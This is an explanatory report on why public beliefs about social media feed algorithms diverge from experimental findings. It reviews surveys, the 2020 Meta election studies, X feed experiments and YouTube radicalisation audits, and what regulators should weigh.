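# What regulators should weigh when perceived and measured AI harms diverge

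## What does it mean for perceived and measured AI harms to diverge?

Governments that regulate algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) have two kinds of information about harm, public beliefs about the technology's effects and the effects researchers have detected. The two often disagree, and social media is the best-documented case. Wike, Smerkovich and Fagan (2026), in *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy*, reported for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, that most people think social media leads to manipulation and division. Much of the blame falls on the software that decides which posts each user sees. Yet during the 2020 US presidential election, university researchers and staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, switched that software off for a group of consenting users and showed them the newest posts first. The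 users' political attitudes did not detectably change over three months, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*.

Strictly, those two findings do not contradict each other. Pew's respondents were judging social media as a whole, over however many years they had in mind. The researchers changed one component of two platforms for three months. In arguments over AI harms, one side very often cites what people fear and the other cites a study of something narrower, so the terms need careful definition.

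### The terms

Perceived harm is the harm that people believe a technology does or will do, as shown in surveys, complaints and political demands. For instance, *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (2026), a companion chapter by the same Pew team, reports that 64% of Americans said social media is harming their democracy. Measured harm is harm that researchers have detected using a stated method in a stated population and period. In another of the 2020 experiments, for example, users knew less about the news after researchers removed reshared posts from their Facebook feeds. A perceived harm may be real, and a measured harm may be small or specific to the time and place of the study.

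A feed algorithm is software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user sees on a platform such as TikTok. Most feed algorithms use machine learning to predict how likely the user is to watch, click or reply to each item, and rank items accordingly. This makes feeds one of the most widely used forms of AI. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026), a study of how well ordinary users understand feed algorithms, notes that scholars widely suspect these algorithms of contributing to political polarisation.

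In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to conditions by chance so that they can attribute any later difference between the groups to the condition. In the 2020 Facebook study, for example, researchers randomly chose which volunteers lost the ranked feed. In an audit, researchers test a system from outside, often with automated accounts, to see what it recommends or decides. For Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), behavioural scientists and volunteers for the UK charity tested TikTok and Instagram and recorded how quickly harmful material appeared without anyone searching for it. Such an audit can show what a platform serves, but not how the material affects viewers.

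The counterfactual is what would have happened without the system or rule under study. Without an estimate of it, even a striking pattern can be hard to interpret. The polling firm Gallup and the Charles F. Kettering Foundation surveyed more than 20,000 US adults in the summer of 2025 and found that heavier users of social media were less likely to think democracy is the best form of government, even after allowing for age and income. The counterfactual here is what the same people would have thought if they had used social media less, which can't be determined from a survey taken at one time. Heavy use may reduce people's support for democracy, or people who already support it less may use social media more. Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (2026) adds that heavier users were also more inclined to believe ordinary citizens can influence what happens in the country.

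The 2020 result on political attitudes is a null result, meaning that researchers could not tell the effect apart from zero. The effect could still be real but too small for the study to detect, just as a letter is too light to register on a bathroom scale.

### What people say they believe

Pollsters mostly ask about social media in general and seldom about its algorithms. Views of its effect on democracy are negative and becoming more so. AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026) reports on a Pew survey of more than 45,000 people in 37 countries. The share who consider social media bad for democracy rose in 16 of the 26 countries where Pew had earlier figures. People in richer countries such as the US, Canada and the UK were more negative than people in Ghana, Kenya or Nigeria, but a majority of respondents still said social media informs people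 and gives them a voice in politics. The Lowy Institute's *Social media and democracy* (2025) reports that 70% of Australians polled thought social media's impact on democracy was negative on balance, while 21% thought it was positive and 8% saw no impact.

For *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), the polling firm YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens in February and March 2026 how concerned they were about "the effects of technology" on 25 topics. About 75% were very or somewhat concerned about its effects on radicalisation and extremism, 74% on political polarisation and 72% on elections. Each respondent saw a random 15 of the topics, so each figure rests on roughly 1,300 answers. The wording covers all technology, so a respondent might have had phones, chatbots or Facebook in mind.

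The same people were less negative about the effects on their own lives. For social media, 53% rated the effects on society as negative, while 30% said so of the effects on their own lives. For AI, the figures were 44% and 26%. Britain has a similar gap. In June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 2,051 British adults how social media usage had affected several groups. Of these adults, 81% said the impact had been negative for children under 16 and 43% for an average person, but only 27% of users said it had been negative for themselves. YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies* also reports that 37% of those aged 18 to 24 think social media has been bad for the over-65s, while just 19% of the over-65s agree.

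These answers cannot all be accurate. As many British users reported a positive effect on themselves as a negative one, so if they are right, the average person is unlikely to be worse off. Either people underrate the harm to themselves or overrate the harm to others. The American question about society allows another explanation, because some harms are hard for any individual to feel. For example, a voter can enjoy Facebook and still live in a more divided country because of it.

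The figures on feed algorithms themselves are more limited. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, while the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. People may hold these preferences for reasons unrelated to harm, such as not wanting to miss their friends' posts.

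### Four kinds of divergence

Belief and measurement can come apart in four ways, and they leave a regulator in quite different positions.

Researchers have looked for some of the harms people fear and not found them. Many people expected ranked feeds to be hardening political attitudes, but taking the feeds away for three months in 2020 made no difference that researchers could detect. How to interpret such a finding depends mainly on how good the search was, and whether the study could have detected a harm of the size people fear.

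For some other harms, researchers have found only part of what people fear. One example is the worry about echo chambers, in which users hear mostly from their own side. The median US Facebook user in 2020 got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from the opposing side. Yet when researchers cut the like-minded share for a group of users, dislike of the other party and belief in false claims did not measurably change. NatCen, the British social research institute, likewise notes that not everyone accepts the argument that social media increases polarisation.

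Researchers also find harms that the public hardly fears. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed, which more Americans say they prefer, increased content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 68.8%. That increase was from a low base of about 2.6% of the average feed, and the same change cut uvicil posts by 43%, so the overall effect is debatable. Exposure to untrustworthy sources is also not the same as harm. Still, 84% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, and a government that responded by moving everyone to chronological feeds might well expose them to more of it.

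Finally, people fear some harms that nobody can measure yet, because they lie in the future. In the same YouGov poll, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. For AI, the closest thing to a measurement of this risk is a forecast. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) cites forecasters with proven records in prediction tournaments, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Such a forecast is disciplined opinion, which may be well worth acting on but belongs with perceived harm until something happens that researchers can count.

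### What a regulator has to decide

A regulator facing any of these has to decide whether to act, what to act on, which tool to use and how long the rule should last.

Public belief counts most in deciding whether to act at all. Australia was the first country to ban social media for children under 16, with 82% of its adults in favour of restricting children's access, and it has since proposed rules that would let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, AsiaOne reported. In Pew Research Center's *Nearly 6 in 10 Americans support a social media ban* (2026), 56% supported a ban for under-16s, 21% opposed it and 23% were unsure. In the same survey of 9,750 adults, 78% wanted social media companies to verify users' ages (Pew Research Center, question-by-question results, 2026). But people can want a rule without expecting much of it. In the British poll, 79% supported an under-16 ban, while 34% thought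 it would be effective at stopping children from creating and using accounts. The poll is therefore good evidence that the public wants something done, but rather poor evidence that a ban would work.

Public belief that a harm exists is less useful for deciding what a rule should target. Someone who says social media harms democracy may be objecting to how posts are ranked, the posts themselves, the hours people spend or the firms. In *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power*, St. Aubin (2026) reported for Pew that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies hold too much political power. Experiments on feeds can't settle that complaint, because a company can have too much political power even if its ranking software has not yet changed anyone's opinions.

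Measurement is especially useful for choosing a regulatory tool. For example, a randomised experiment can test the effects of labelling AI-generated material, which is a popular proposal. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written arguments about policy proposals, on subjects such as drug importation and the liability of social media platforms, and found that telling people AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. Regulators may still want labels so that readers know where a text came from, but they need a different tool if they are worried about mass persuasion by AI.

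A permanent law based on either measured or perceived harm will eventually rest on outdated evidence. Companies constantly rewrite their ranking software, so a 2020 result from Facebook applies to a product that has since changed. Opinion also changes, as the rise in 16 countries shows.

People's beliefs about these harms can also mislead because the technology under suspicion supplies much of what people know about each other. *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (Lloyd, 2026) reports the psychologist Jay Van Bavel's argument that social media reflects society in a distorted way, like a funhouse mirror. If Van Bavel is right, people who judge how divided their country is by what they see on their phones will get it wrong, and a platform could spread the belief in division without having caused the division. Misjudging one's neighbours may be a harm in its own right, but it is a different harm from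 polarisation, and a rule aimed at one could easily miss the other.

Measurements of harm mislead mostly through what they leave out. Posts, for example, are easier to count than their effects on people. The British think tank IPPR found that platforms show users twice as much content from strangers as from friends and family, and in IPPR's *Revealed* one of its researchers concludes that platforms are making people more isolated. The count may be sound, but the researcher inferred the isolation from it. Researchers are also limited by the access they are given. In the 2020 project, Meta could not censor the findings and the academics had the final say over what they wrote, but the company could turn down a study design on legal, privacy or practical grounds. The results therefore cover only questions that were feasible to ask inside a cooperating company during one election, and a regulator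 has to judge how far those questions stand in for the ones the public had in mind.

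## Do social media feeds change political attitudes?

Most complaints about feed algorithms reflect a worry that software which chooses what people read will, over time, change what they think. For a long time researchers could seldom test this, because only the platforms could alter a feed. Meta cooperated with researchers on the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, and two later teams found ways to run their own on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help.

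Researchers changed much of what people saw on Facebook and Instagram but detected almost no effect on their political attitudes. The two teams that studied X did detect changes in attitudes. These results are easier to reconcile than they look once we consider what each team changed and for whom.

### The experiments Meta allowed

In August and September 2020, Meta put invitations to join the study at the top of American users' feeds. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose its 15 other outside researchers. Meta's staff made the changes to volunteers' accounts, and the volunteers answered surveys before and after the 3 November election.

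The best-known experiment tested a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), published by Princeton SPIA, the public affairs school where lead author Andrew Guess teaches. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that the chronological group spent far less time on both platforms. Some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The group's feeds also carried more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources.

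The chronological feed reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources on Facebook from 53.7% to 48.1%, but it also reduced the share from opposing sources, from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from friends with moderate views and sources with mixed audiences made up more of the feed instead.

Guess also led an experiment on reshares, the posts that a friend, group or page passes on from someone else. Critics blame reshares for making inflammatory material go viral. The team removed them from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. The share of posts from their friends fell by ten percentage points, and posts from groups and pages mostly replaced those posts. The volunteers were heavy Facebook users. By Iyer's account, the control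 group spent 73% more time on it each day than the average American monthly user, and the group without reshares still spent 64% more.

A third team, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), tested the echo chamber directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They used a Meta classifier that scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by the average of their audiences. For three months they demoted everything from sources on a user's own side, including nonpolitical posts. They chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some feeds nearly empty. In a sample of 23,377 users, the average treated user saw 92 like-minded items out of 255 on a typical day, compared with 143 out of 267 in the control group. Neutral sources gained more of the space than opposing ones did. Users also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts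 they still saw, which partly offset the treatment.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, went further by paying people to stay off the platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% earned $150 for staying off it for the six weeks before the election, and the others earned $25 for staying off for one week. The control group's week away made the two groups' experiences more alike, so they differed by five weeks off the platform. During those five weeks, the $150 payment cut daily use by about 83%.

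In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election, in an experiment with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Most presidential adverts targeted the party's own supporters, and fundraising appeals were the most common type, so there was less persuasion to remove than public concern about online political advertising might suggest.

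### What happened to attitudes

The researchers were most interested in affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party, and issue polarisation, which is the distance between the two parties' supporters on policy questions. They express effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people differ on an outcome. For scale, college graduates in the deactivation study scored 0.54 s.d. higher than non-graduates on knowledge of recent news.

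By that measure, the political effects were tiny. The chronological feed did not significantly change political knowledge or either kind of polarisation. Removing reshares did not change polarisation either, but it reduced news knowledge within the sample. Guess, quoted by Princeton SPIA, explains that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance reshares inform people.

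Nyhan and colleagues committed in advance to eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (s.d.) of zero. The eighth, on how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 s.d. in the direction of more partisanship, and was less precise. The team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 s.d. on every measure. They also tested whether some groups of users reacted differently, based on ideology, digital literacy, previous exposure and other characteristics. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no such groups in 272 comparisons.

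Part of the explanation may be that people see little politics on Facebook. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) notes that falsehoods are also a very small part of what circulates, and that Americans rarely share them.

Quitting Facebook altogether had slightly larger effects. People who left scored 0.098 s.d. lower on news knowledge and 0.167 s.d. lower on an index of political participation, the latter mostly because they signed fewer online petitions and posted less about politics. Their turnout did not measurably change. A later deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, again found lower news knowledge, along with slightly higher well-being.

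Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook for five weeks reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a reduction of 0.062 to almost exactly zero, and they did not count the result as significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested. They note that affective polarisation in the US has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the estimate is right, five weeks off Facebook undid roughly a year and a half of that growth, though how much this matters depends on how long the effect lasts.

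A smaller experiment before the 2018 midterm elections found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 s.d. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues found no such effect and could rule out effects as small as 0.04 s.d. They suggest that people get so much political content from other sources during a presidential election that removing one source matters less. If so, an election may be a poor time to look for the effects of a feed, although it is when people worry about them most.

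The estimate for vote choice is harder to dismiss. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce Donald Trump's net support by the equivalent of about 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote within the sample. The confidence interval excluded zero, but the result narrowly missed the stricter threshold the team had set in advance. Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so an effect that psychologists would consider minor can decide a close election. Even with nearly 20,000 participants, the experiment did not settle whether this effect exists.

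Removing political adverts had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout, campaign contributions or views of the candidates, among Democrats or Republicans.

### How Meta and the academics described the results

Four of the project's papers appeared on 27 July 2023. That day Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published the company's account, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He wrote that the findings added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarisation or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. He also conceded that the questions were not fully settled. That concession and the word "alone" make the statement defensible, but a hurried reader would probably have concluded that researchers had cleared Facebook.

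The academics were more careful about what they had tested. Iyer lists three cautions from the chronological-feed paper. Three months may be too short for changes in a feed to affect polarisation, and results from the US may not hold elsewhere. The friends of people in the chronological group also still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends saw and then posted or shared.

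Nyhan and colleagues added that they could not measure the effects of years of earlier Facebook use. They also reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, because increasing it might have done harm. They warned that more like-minded content could polarise people more than less of it would depolarise them. What later happened on X supported this concern.

There was also some disagreement about the researchers' independence. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor, observed the project as its rapporteur. Clegg approvingly quoted his summary of the null results. But Wagner also concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, though he called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Meta paid for the research, and several of the academics on the advertising paper disclosed earlier research funding, fees or travel from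 the company. These ties matter more for which questions the project studied than for its results. They are no sign that anyone manipulated the results, since the researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance.

### The dispute over the comparison feed

The chronological-feed experiment compared a chronological feed with Facebook's ranked feed as it ran that autumn. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this was not Facebook's usual feed. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

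Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links over the year around the experiment, Bagchi and colleagues found that from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24%. This period includes roughly the last seven weeks of the experiment.

The original team reported that the ranked feed carried 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by the full 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have carried only about 22% less, roughly half the reported difference. This is a rough estimate, because the changes did not last for the whole experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election falsehoods at the time may have made their estimate of the drop too low.

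A later Meta project paper on how posts spread supports this conclusion. The researchers found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell to near zero in the two weeks before the election, and they attributed the drop largely to the emergency measures.

Guess and colleagues had cautioned in the original paper that the results might have been different if Facebook had been using another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues quote this caveat and reply that a comparison feed that changes partway through is a different problem, because it affects the study's validity as well as how widely its findings apply. They have a point, since a reader who knew only the published paper would have concluded that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation, when part of that protection came from a temporary measure that Meta later withdrew.

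The criticism is less damaging to the findings on attitudes. The critics suggest that other findings might not replicate, and a null result from a comparison with an unusually clean feed is weaker evidence about the ordinary one. But changes that Meta made after the vote cannot explain the deactivation results, because those participants got their accounts back on 4 November. The changes also would not easily explain the results of the experiment on like-minded sources, where both groups had the same ranked feed except that one group's feed demoted those sources.

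The episode also shows a general problem with studying platforms. Researchers publish their plans in advance, but companies do not announce changes to their algorithms. As Bagchi and colleagues note, a company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its feed.

### Switching the algorithm on

Each of the Meta experiments took something away from existing users, most of whom had used a ranked feed for years. Turning off an algorithm may not undo the effects it has already had on their attitudes.

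X made it possible to test the other direction, because in 2023 its users could choose between a chronological tab, "Following", and an algorithmic one, "For you", which also showed posts from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned tab. The experiment ran for an average of seven weeks between July and September 2023, and 4,965 people finished it.

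The team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on, s.d. (95% interval) | Algorithm switched off, s.d. |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and current-affairs attitudes | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
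| Investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |

Positive numbers mean more conservative views or more use of X. None of the effects in the right-hand column is statistically significant.

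People who moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively (1.8 to 13.0). Both intervals are wide, and an effect near the bottom of either would be hard to notice. The shifts seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test differences between groups reliably.

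In the X experiment, neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with. The Facebook and Instagram experiments also found no effect on affective polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the accounts people followed were the likely reason why turning the algorithm on had an effect but turning it off did not. A subset of participants recorded their feeds with a browser extension. In these feeds, the algorithm favoured posts by political activists, cut those by news organisations by 58%, and promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative accounts (0.17 s.d., interval 0.03 to 0.31), and conservative activists in particular.

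Users who returned to the chronological feed kept following the accounts they had picked up on the algorithmic feed. The team compared what the "Following" tab would show each group. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for people who had never switched. The algorithm therefore still affected what people would see in the chronological feed, because it had influenced which accounts they followed.

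The same mechanism could explain the Meta null result. If ranked feeds had steered Facebook users towards particular pages and groups for years, a chronological feed would still show posts from those pages and groups, so much of the effect of that steering would remain. Nobody has shown that this happened on Facebook.

The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the two groups. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they may react differently to being steered. They were also a little older and more educated, and they used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not change the effects, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in personality. Chance is a weaker objection, because the group that switched the algorithm off was three times larger, so a reversal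 of similar size should have been detectable.

Independent researchers who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) judged the experiment rigorous but were cautious about applying it to other places. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome argued that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in the US in 2023 happened to be conservative material. Elsewhere the effect might go the other way. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that X keeps changing its algorithm, so the results could be different today. The experiment predates Elon Musk's endorsement of Trump by about a year, and both researchers are surely right that a 2023 estimate goes out of date quickly.

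### Changing what the feed promotes

Switching an entire algorithm on or off changes many things at once, so it may increase one kind of harmful content while reducing another, and the effects can cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead moved only the kind of post they suspected of causing harm.

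The method did not need X's permission. Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed as it loaded and sent it to a server. A large language model there scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that showed at least four signs were counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

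The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. The researchers left the feeds unaltered for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%, and added more hostile posts for others, which raised their exposure by 23%. Each treatment had its own control group.

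Afterwards, participants rated the opposing party's supporters on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.11 degrees warmer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues calculate that these shifts equal about three years of the trend in affective polarisation in the US. Participants who saw less hostility also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

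These results deserve some caution. Both thermometer intervals come close to zero. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer and saw a fair amount of politics there, the group most likely to show an effect. The final survey took place the day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows how long the warmth lasted. On the other hand, opposite treatments had opposite effects, which is hard to explain by chance alone, and about three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

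Neither treatment significantly changed use of X, which is the finding of most interest to a platform. Political posts did get more engagement than others, and the researchers infer that a feed ranked by engagement is probably already amplifying hostile posts, simply because they are political.

### Reading the experiments together

The results on the two platforms may differ partly because the experiments changed people's feeds by different amounts. Facebook classed about 3% of what the control group saw as uncivil, and reducing like-minded sources lowered that share only from 3.15% to 2.81%. The chronological feed cut uncivil posts by nearly half but also added political and untrustworthy ones. On X, Piccardi's team removed almost all of a category that made up a tenth of the feed and left the rest unchanged. The comparison is rough because the two classifiers measure different things,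 but the difference is large.

The results are also closer in size than the headlines suggest. The experiment on X found an effect equal to three years' worth of polarisation, while Allcott and colleagues found no significant effect from leaving Facebook. But their interval runs from zero to a reduction of 0.062 s.d., which by their own benchmark is also about three years' worth. Both results could be consistent with an effect of one or two years' worth.

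The answer also depends on which attitude is measured. Pollsters ask about polarisation, and most of the 2020 experiments tested for it. X's algorithm moved opinions on immigration, Trump and Ukraine in one direction without increasing dislike between the parties' supporters. Many people would object to a feed that tilts opinion towards one side, but a study of affective polarisation alone would miss that effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that the uncertain estimate of Facebook's effect on the Trump vote leans the same way as their own.

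None of these experiments can show how much feeds have contributed to the rise in polarisation over decades. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* compares the effects in the Meta experiments, all below 0.03 s.d., with a long-run national rise of 1.1 s.d. It concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media made a substantial contribution, but gives other reasons to doubt that it did. Effects measured over a few weeks might add up over ten years, or they might fade and be replaced, and the data support neither assumption.

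The findings also may not transfer between platforms. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who co-led the Meta project: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". Researchers can now check this without asking a company first, if people use the platform in a browser.

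The larger gap is that these experiments don't measure how feeds affect people outside them. When researchers change one person's feed, that person's friends, newspapers and politicians stay the same, but all of those might change if a country changed everyone's feed. Allcott and colleagues expect that removing Facebook altogether could alter what news outlets cover. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo told Science Media Centre Spain that journalists and politicians carry what happens on X into the press and parliament, where it reaches people who have never opened the app. These people would count as unaffected in any experiment on individual users, which could therefore understate a feed's political effect.

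## Does YouTube's recommendation system radicalise viewers?

Critics of Facebook mostly worry that its feed hardens opinions people already hold. Many critics of YouTube make a more serious charge, that its software leads people with ordinary opinions to extremists. YouTube recommends videos on its home page and in a sidebar next to the current video, and autoplay starts another video if the viewer does nothing. YouTube says recommendations drive about 70% of viewing time. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that the system "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

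Researchers have since tested this idea with automated accounts, real viewers and a replica of the site. They have mostly found that recommendations give viewers more of what they are already watching, without becoming steadily more extreme. However, YouTube changed the system in 2019, and most of the good evidence comes from after that.

### Three claims about recommendations

In an echo chamber, a viewer sees mostly videos that agree with their politics. In a rabbit hole, YouTube keeps recommending videos like the current one, so the choice narrows to one subject or outlook. On a radicalisation pathway, the recommendations also become more extreme as the viewer follows them. For example, someone who takes up jogging is in a rabbit hole if they soon see only jogging videos, and on a pathway if the videos move on to marathons and then ultramarathons.

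These definitions broadly follow Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), who measured the three separately in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*. Many other researchers use "rabbit hole" to mean a radicalisation pathway, as Brown's team did in its 2022 Brookings summary of an early analysis, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*. Two teams can therefore seem to disagree about rabbit holes when they have measured different things.

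### YouTube's 2019 changes

In early 2019, after two years of criticism, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Its examples included videos that claimed the earth is flat or gave false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. The Markup reported that the videos would stay on the site.

YouTube later said that viewing through recommendations had fallen by 50% for borderline content and harmful misinformation, and by 70% for channels that users did not subscribe to. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* that nobody had independently checked either figure against records of what people watched.

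Researchers who collected recommendations in 2020 or later were therefore studying a system that YouTube had already changed in response to the complaint. If they found no radicalisation, the critics may have been wrong all along, or YouTube may have fixed the problem.

### Evidence from before the changes

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for radicalisation in the comments under videos. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and sorted the channels into mainstream media, the alt-right (an online white nationalist movement) and two milder groups, the "alt-lite" and the "Intellectual Dark Web" (a loose set of commentators who oppose progressive politics). By tracking accounts across channels over time, they found that people who commented on the milder channels were more likely to comment later on alt-right ones.

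This is good evidence that some people moved towards the extreme, but they may have followed a recommendation, a link on another site or their own curiosity. Most viewers never comment, and those who do may be unusually committed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined recommendations separately, without using viewing history. They found that alt-lite videos were easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but that alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations. They found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right.

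Homa Hosseinmardi of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues instead used browsing records from more than 300,000 YouTube users. An early version of the paper, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*, gives the period as January 2016 to December 2019, most of it before the changes. A summary from the university's CSSLab, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, gives three reasons to doubt the pathway. People who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web. Only 36% of far-right views came straight after another video, while nearly 55% came from an outside link, a search or YouTube's home page. Far-right viewing also became less common later in a session, whereas a pathway should have made it more common.

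The 55% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the home page consists largely of recommendations. Browsing records also show what people clicked but not what YouTube offered them, so they cannot measure how strongly its recommendations steered viewers. The team also found individuals whose viewing became more radical. For the years before 2019, one large study is consistent with the radicalisation pathway and another is evidence against it, but neither recorded what YouTube recommended to real users.

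### Videos that agree with the viewer

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts, known as sock puppets. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The team based a video's position on which prominent partisans the people who shared it followed on Twitter. The accounts then opened YouTube's home page and followed autoplay recommendations from a starting video.

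The first video on the home page was very left for 58% of very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of very-right accounts. Counting any video on the account's own side raises these figures to 77% and 81.7%. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, the own-side shares were lower, at 57.2% and 68.7%. Partisan accounts thus saw mostly videos from their own side, along with a fair number of others.

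Real viewers are rarely so single-minded, since political news made up only about 11% of YouTube viewing in the browsing records from 2016 to 2019. Brown and colleagues therefore used real people's accounts. In autumn 2020 they recruited 1,639 American users, had them install a browser plug-in that recorded their recommendations, and started each on one of 24 videos. Some participants clicked on whatever interested them most. Others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation, which separated the algorithm's effect from that of their own choices.

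Republicans saw somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when they chose videos freely, but not when they followed fixed rules. Brown and colleagues conclude that YouTube users are in mild echo chambers, created mostly by their own choices. In the 2022 analysis of 527 people, the team had found a very small difference even under fixed rules and attributed it to the algorithm.

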